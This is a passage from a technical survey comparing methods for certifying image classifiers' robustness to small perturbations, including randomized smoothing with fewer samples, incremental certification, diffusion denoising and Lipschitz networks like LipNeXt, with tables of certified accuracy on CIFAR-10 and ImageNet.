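Trained weights are a more serious obstacle. If the mean squared error over random networks is 0.0001, at most 1% of them have an error above 0.1, but this doesn't bound the error of a trained network, which isn't drawn from the same distribution. Training may well produce pairs of units like y and −y, whose strong correlation violates the assumption that different units are nearly independent. Depth is also a problem, since the CIFAR-10 network in Cohen and colleagues' experiments has 110 layers, and the cumulant algorithms already performed poorly with eight.

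The evidence on trained networks is limited to lower-order methods. The MNIST test by Wright and colleagues, which used only means and covariances, is encouraging. Wu and colleagues also mention Fischer and co-authors (2022), who used similar calculations to train small models on tasks such as MNIST. Wu and colleagues consider higher-order methods for trained networks an open problem. They expect a solution to separate the structure that training has created from the randomness that remains, which they think will probably require access to the training history.

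### Bounding the propagation error

A certificate for a particular trained network needs a proven bound on the propagation error. One general approach compares the assumed distribution with the true one at each layer. If turning one into the other requires moving points by an average distance δ, the later layers can multiply this distance by at most the product of their Lipschitz constants. Adding up the resulting distances for all layers gives a bound on the average error in the logits.

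This bound is useless for deep networks. Even with a product of 10³⁰, the low end of Voráček and Hein's estimate, the Gaussian assumption at an early layer would have to be accurate to within about 10⁻³² to keep the final error below 0.01.

Accounting for even a small proven error would reduce the radius considerably. Suppose the Gaussian approximation to the margin has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the true margin differs from it by 0.01 on average. For any t > 0, the true margin can be negative only if the Gaussian one is below t or the two differ by at least t, which happens with probability at most Φ(t − 2) + 0.01/t. This bound is smallest at t ≈ 0.32, which gives p_A ≥ 0.922 and a radius of 1.42σ, compared with 2.0σ if the error is ignored.

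Another approach propagates upper and lower bounds instead of estimates. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) does this for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random variables. Its algorithm works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, and encloses the network's prediction between piecewise linear functions. This gives lower and upper bounds on the prediction that hold for every input in a given set.

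In their problem the randomness is in the weights rather than the input, but one can rewrite smoothing in this form by adding a first layer that copies the image and adds an independent Gaussian bias to every pixel. This bias is exactly the smoothing noise, and the remaining weights stay fixed. Bounds for this network over a ball around x would be the uniform bounds that a surrogate needs, but their usefulness would depend on how far apart they are. The noise reaches far beyond the certified radius and switches many ReLUs on and off, so the upper and lower piecewise linear functions would either need a great many pieces or be far apart.

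## How do these methods compare with cheaper sampling and with Lipschitz networks?

The advantage of a surrogate depends on the alternative. Surrogates are usually compared with a standard certificate, which takes 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per image, but sampling can often certify a useful radius with a few hundred. A Lipschitz network, whose design limits how fast its output can change, needs no noise average, and one pass gives both a prediction and a certificate for that prediction.

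### Stopping when the answer is clear

CERTIFY fixes the number of copies in advance, so it uses as many on easy images as on hard ones. The user can't simply check the count as it grows and stop when it looks favorable, because each check is another chance to overestimate p_A, and α bounds the probability of that error for only one check.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) solves this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives new intervals for p_A as the number of copies grows, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these intervals contain p_A, so the user can stop sampling at any time. One construction computes a new Clopper-Pearson interval each time the number of copies doubles and divides α among the intervals.

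A second construction uses imaginary bets to test whether p_A could equal some value p. A bettor starts with one unit of money and, before each noisy copy, divides all the money they have between "agrees" and "disagrees" with the class that the procedure has picked. After H agreements in t copies, the bettor puts a share (H + ½)/(t + 1) on "agrees". A correct stake on "agrees" pays 1/p times the amount, and a correct stake on "disagrees" pays 1/(1 − p) times. If p_A equals p, these odds are fair, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The procedure rules out p if the money reaches 1/α.

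To certify one chosen radius r, the procedure only has to rule out values of p_A up to Φ(r/σ). With σ = 1, r = 0.5 and α = 0.001, this threshold is 0.691. If every copy agrees, the money passes 1,000 after 25 copies. A fixed sample of 19 would also be enough, since 0.001^(1/19) = 0.695 is above the threshold, but only if the user chose that size in advance. The bets take about 75 copies if 90% agree, and roughly 74,000 if 70% agree, because 0.70 is so close to the threshold.

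Voráček measured the average number of copies needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image has a given certified radius at σ = 1, and compared it with the number needed by an earlier method by Horváth et al., which tries up to four fixed sample sizes, from 100 to 120,000.

| Radius | Four fixed sizes | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,130 |

The betting method took 0.05 to 0.17 seconds per image. The average number of noisy copies it needs depends on the network, and on a retrained network of the same design the averages were 2,206, 1,665 and 3,932. Betting also gives less information than CERTIFY does with 100,000 copies, because it answers yes or no at one radius instead of finding the largest radius the image allows. Most of the saving disappears if the user wants a precise estimate of p_A. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.01 took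 about 200,000 copies on average, and a width of 0.03 took about 21,000.

Two of Voráček's other changes need no extra forward passes. The first randomizes the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is otherwise slightly too conservative. This typically adds about 0.03σ to the radius when all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. The second also bounds the runner-up class's probability and uses the two-class formula. It helps more, raising the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61 on one CIFAR-10 network at σ = 1.

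### Accepting a smaller radius

A simpler economy is to keep CERTIFY's fixed sample but make it smaller. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, measured what this costs, using the networks that Cohen and colleagues had released. These are the average certified radii at σ = 0.25:

| | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
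|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 |
| ImageNet | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 |

They also derive a rule of thumb. With n copies, the lower bound on p_A falls short of the true value by about z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. Putting this into the radius formula and simplifying, they find that the average radius is about

1 − 1.64z/√n

of what an exact average would give. The predicted loss is 16% with 1,000 copies and 51% with 100.

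The rule is too optimistic for images on which the classifier is very confident. When p_A is 0.9999, the exact radius is 3.72σ, but the radius certified with 1,000 copies is at most 2.46σ, a loss of at least 34%. This may be why cutting the number of copies from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 30% on ImageNet and only 17% on CIFAR-10.

Chen et al. (2022) choose the number of noisy copies separately for each image. They get a rough estimate of p_A from a small first sample, then choose a sample large enough to keep the expected loss of radius near a set limit. Voráček points out that this limit is only heuristic. A confidence sequence could enforce it.

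All of these procedures draw fresh noise after the image arrives, so like CERTIFY they keep their guarantee when an attacker chooses the image.

### Reusing earlier samples

Developers often compress a network after training it, for example by storing the weights as 8-bit integers (quantization) or deleting the smallest ones (pruning). The old certificates don't apply to the compressed network, and certifying it from scratch takes the full number of copies again. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reuse the earlier work as follows:

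1. When certifying the original network, store its vote on each noisy copy and the random seed that produced the noise.
2. Run the compressed network on some of the same copies and count the disagreements.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound ζ on the probability that the two networks disagree.
4. Subtract ζ from the old lower bound on p_A, and report the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ).

The subtraction is valid because the compressed network can lose a vote only where the two networks disagree. The radius comes from the earlier formula for certifying g, with ζ in place of ε. The error has a proven statistical bound at the input being certified, which most surrogates lack.

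The method needs fewer samples because a rate near zero is easier to estimate than one near one half. To reach an error of 0.5 percentage points with 99% confidence, a true rate of 5% takes 41,500 samples and a rate of 50% takes 216,900. In tests with 1,000 copies per image, ζ averaged 0.009 for a quantized 110-layer CIFAR-10 network and 0.006 for a quantized ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Ugare and colleagues report certification up to 4.1 times as fast as starting again.

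Like any error in p_A, ζ reduces the radius most when the old bound is close to 1, so the algorithm goes back to ordinary sampling in that case. It also needs stored votes for the same image, so it speeds up repeated tests on a fixed set of images but not the certification of new images that reach a deployed system.

### Denoising before classifying

Sampling works badly on a network that has never seen noisy images. A denoiser can fix this without retraining the classifier. In 2020, Salman et al. proposed removing the noise from each noisy copy before classifying it. The certificate remains valid because the smoothing theorem allows any base classifier, including one that begins with a denoiser.

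Carlini et al. (2022) used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. They match the model's noise setting to σ and remove the noise in a single step. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoised image equals

x + σ(true noise − estimated noise),

with both noises in units of one standard deviation. The classifier therefore receives an image that still contains the denoiser's mistakes, and on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images the distance from the original grew with σ. To reduce the damage, they search for noise that makes the denoised image hard to classify and train the classifier on the results. They report the best certified accuracies to date for ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

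*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies a long sequence of denoising steps that adapt to the image, and reports better certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. Denoising improves what sampling can certify, but each noisy copy takes more computation because it passes through a denoiser as well as a classifier.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

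Suppose that a two-class network gives a score f(x), whose sign decides the class, and that this score changes by at most K per unit of distance. The score cannot reach zero within a distance of |f(x)|/K, so that is a certified radius. With more classes, the margin between the top two logits takes the place of the score. If the vector of logits is 1-Lipschitz, the difference between any two of them changes by at most √2 per unit, and the radius is

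(z₁ − z₂)/√2,

where z₁ and z₂ are the two largest logits. A margin of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.141.

The certificate for a Lipschitz network resembles the L-bound, but the limit on the network's slope comes from its weights rather than from an assumption that the network equals a Gaussian average. The certificate also applies to the network that makes the prediction.

The product of an ordinary network's layer Lipschitz constants is usually enormous, so the radius computed from it is too small to be useful. The product equals the network's true Lipschitz constant only if every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as it can. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might do the opposite. The two layers together leave every perturbation unchanged, but the product of their Lipschitz constants is 4.

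Scaling each layer down until its constant is 1 makes K small, but the layer may then preserve length in only one direction and shrink it in the others. If typical differences between images kept 80% of their length at each of 32 layers, only 0.08% would be left, and the margins would be tiny. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so their constant is exactly 1 and no direction shrinks.

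Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that most of these networks had no more than 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales the approach to two billion parameters. Each training step multiplies the current matrix by a very nearly exact rotation, calculated with a short Taylor series. At the end of each epoch, the method replaces the result with the closest exactly orthogonal matrix to remove the accumulated error.

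An image network also has to combine information from neighboring positions, normally by convolution, which takes weighted sums over small patches. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel (with the image edges wrapped around) preserves length only if it has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which means it just shifts the channel and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing. Without the shifts, accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. In place of ReLUs, the network takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels, which also preserves length.

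### Accuracy at the same radius

Research on Lipschitz networks usually reports radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424.

| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Unattacked | 0.141 | 0.282 | 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million, with generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
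| 512 million, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without additional data, the larger model overfits and loses certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Adding training images from a diffusion model more than reverses the loss.

On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter design certifies 41.2% of images at radius 0.141 and 22.4% at radius 1.0, with a separately trained network for each radius. The two networks have ordinary accuracies of 57.0% and 41.0%, respectively. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison certified 14.2% at radius 1.0. At radius 0.141, the design beats BRONet, which has 86 million parameters and used generated training data, by only half a percentage point.

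The next table compares LipNeXt's best results with sampled results from Voráček and Hein (CIFAR-10), Cohen and colleagues (ImageNet at radius 0.141) and Lin and colleagues (ImageNet at radius 1.0). A certificate for one radius also covers every smaller radius, so a result published at radius 0.5 is a lower bound for the results at smaller radii.

| | LipNeXt | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 81.7% | at least 60.2% |
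| CIFAR-10, 0.282 | 68.6% | at least 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.424 | 55.8% | at least 60.2% |
| ImageNet, 0.141 | 41.2% | at least 49% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 22.4% | 34.6% |

Sampling does better on ImageNet and at the largest CIFAR-10 radius. At the two smaller CIFAR-10 radii, the minimum is too low to show whether it does. None of the sampled results uses a diffusion denoiser, so the best sampled figures are probably higher.

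This is only a rough comparison. The base models and training data differ, and the sampled results use σ = 0.25 except in the last row, which uses 0.5. Sampled certificates also have a failure probability, normally 0.001, and researchers tend to compute them for at most 1,000 test images because sampling is slow.

Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% failure rate α makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering α requires many more copies. But when the votes are unanimous, the number of copies needed for a given radius is proportional to ln(1/α), so cutting the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles that number. When 90% of 100,000 copies agree, the same change lowers the radius by less than 0.01σ. A Lipschitz certificate has no failure probability in exact arithmetic, but a rigorous one must still account for rounding error, as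 with linear classifiers.

### All the approaches side by side

| Approach | Passes to predict | Passes to certify | Extra training | What the guarantee needs | Largest dataset tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY and PREDICT | 100 to 10,000 | 100,100 | Noisy images | Fresh noise | ImageNet |
| Early stopping | As PREDICT | About 500 to 4,000 on average* | Noisy images | Fresh noise | CIFAR-10 |
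| Smaller fixed sample | As PREDICT | 100 to 1,000* | Noisy images | Fresh noise | ImageNet |
| Incremental smoothing | As PREDICT | Up to 4.1 times faster than from scratch* | Noisy images | Stored votes for the same image | ImageNet |
| Diffusion denoising | As PREDICT* | As CERTIFY* | None if both models exist | Fresh noise | ImageNet |
| Decision stumps | One exact calculation* | The same calculation | New ensemble | Two classes | Two-class image sets |
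| Splitting noise | 662 to 3,091 | The same passes | Split images | Pixels with 256 levels, ℓ1 attacks | ImageNet |
| HeatSmoothing | 1 | 1,000 to 10,000 | One epoch to five rounds | Fresh noise; covers only the smoothed v | ImageNet |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 1 plus a Jacobian* | The same, plus Dirichlet draws | None | Accurate linear and Dirichlet models, unproven | ImageNet |
| Symbolic Gaussian Smoothing | 1 moment calculation* | The same calculation | Not required by the formulas | Exact moments and a valid bound on p_A | Fashion-MNIST |
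| RRISE | 1 | 1 | Sampled targets, then calibration | Inputs distributed like the calibration set | Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) |
| LipNeXt | 1* | 1* | From scratch | A valid Lipschitz bound on the weights | ImageNet |

Figures marked with an asterisk are not directly comparable with CERTIFY's pass count. Early stopping tests only whether a chosen radius can be certified, and its averages come from σ = 1. The smaller fixed samples certify smaller radii, and the incremental figure excludes the original run. Each denoised copy passes through two models, and a moment calculation can take as much computation as thousands of ordinary passes. A pass through LipNeXt's largest network uses about 80 times as many parameters as a pass through ResNet-50.

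The failure probabilities differ too, since CERTIFY's applies to each image and RRISE's only on average over images.

### Which approach fits which use

RRISE suits a fixed model that answers many ordinary queries, because one round of sampling serves all later images. Park and colleagues estimate that this preparation saves computation overall after about 100,000 queries, if each query would otherwise take 10,000 noisy copies. If early stopping cut the sampling to 2,000 copies per query, that threshold would rise to about 500,000 queries. A developer who can train a new model might prefer a Lipschitz network, which needs no calibration set.

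Lipschitz networks and sampling with fresh noise both keep their guarantees when an attacker chooses the inputs. RRISE's calibration doesn't cover such inputs, and the one-pass certificates of HeatSmoothing and Laplace-Bridged Smoothing rest on unproven approximations. Sampling currently certifies more ImageNet images than a Lipschitz network does, but is much slower.

The best-supported option for an off-the-shelf model is to add a denoiser in front of it and use sampling. This leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and keeps the full guarantee. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing also works on existing models and is much faster, but its radii may be invalid.

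On a small device, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing's speedups of up to 494-fold are attractive for the same reason and carry the same risk. At two bytes per parameter, a LipNeXt model with 64 million parameters takes up about 128 megabytes, and the two-billion-parameter version about 4 gigabytes. If the device must keep its existing network and that network handles noise well, certifying a small radius by sampling may be practical. At σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.5 takes 301 noisy copies that all receive the same label, while 0.125 takes 19.
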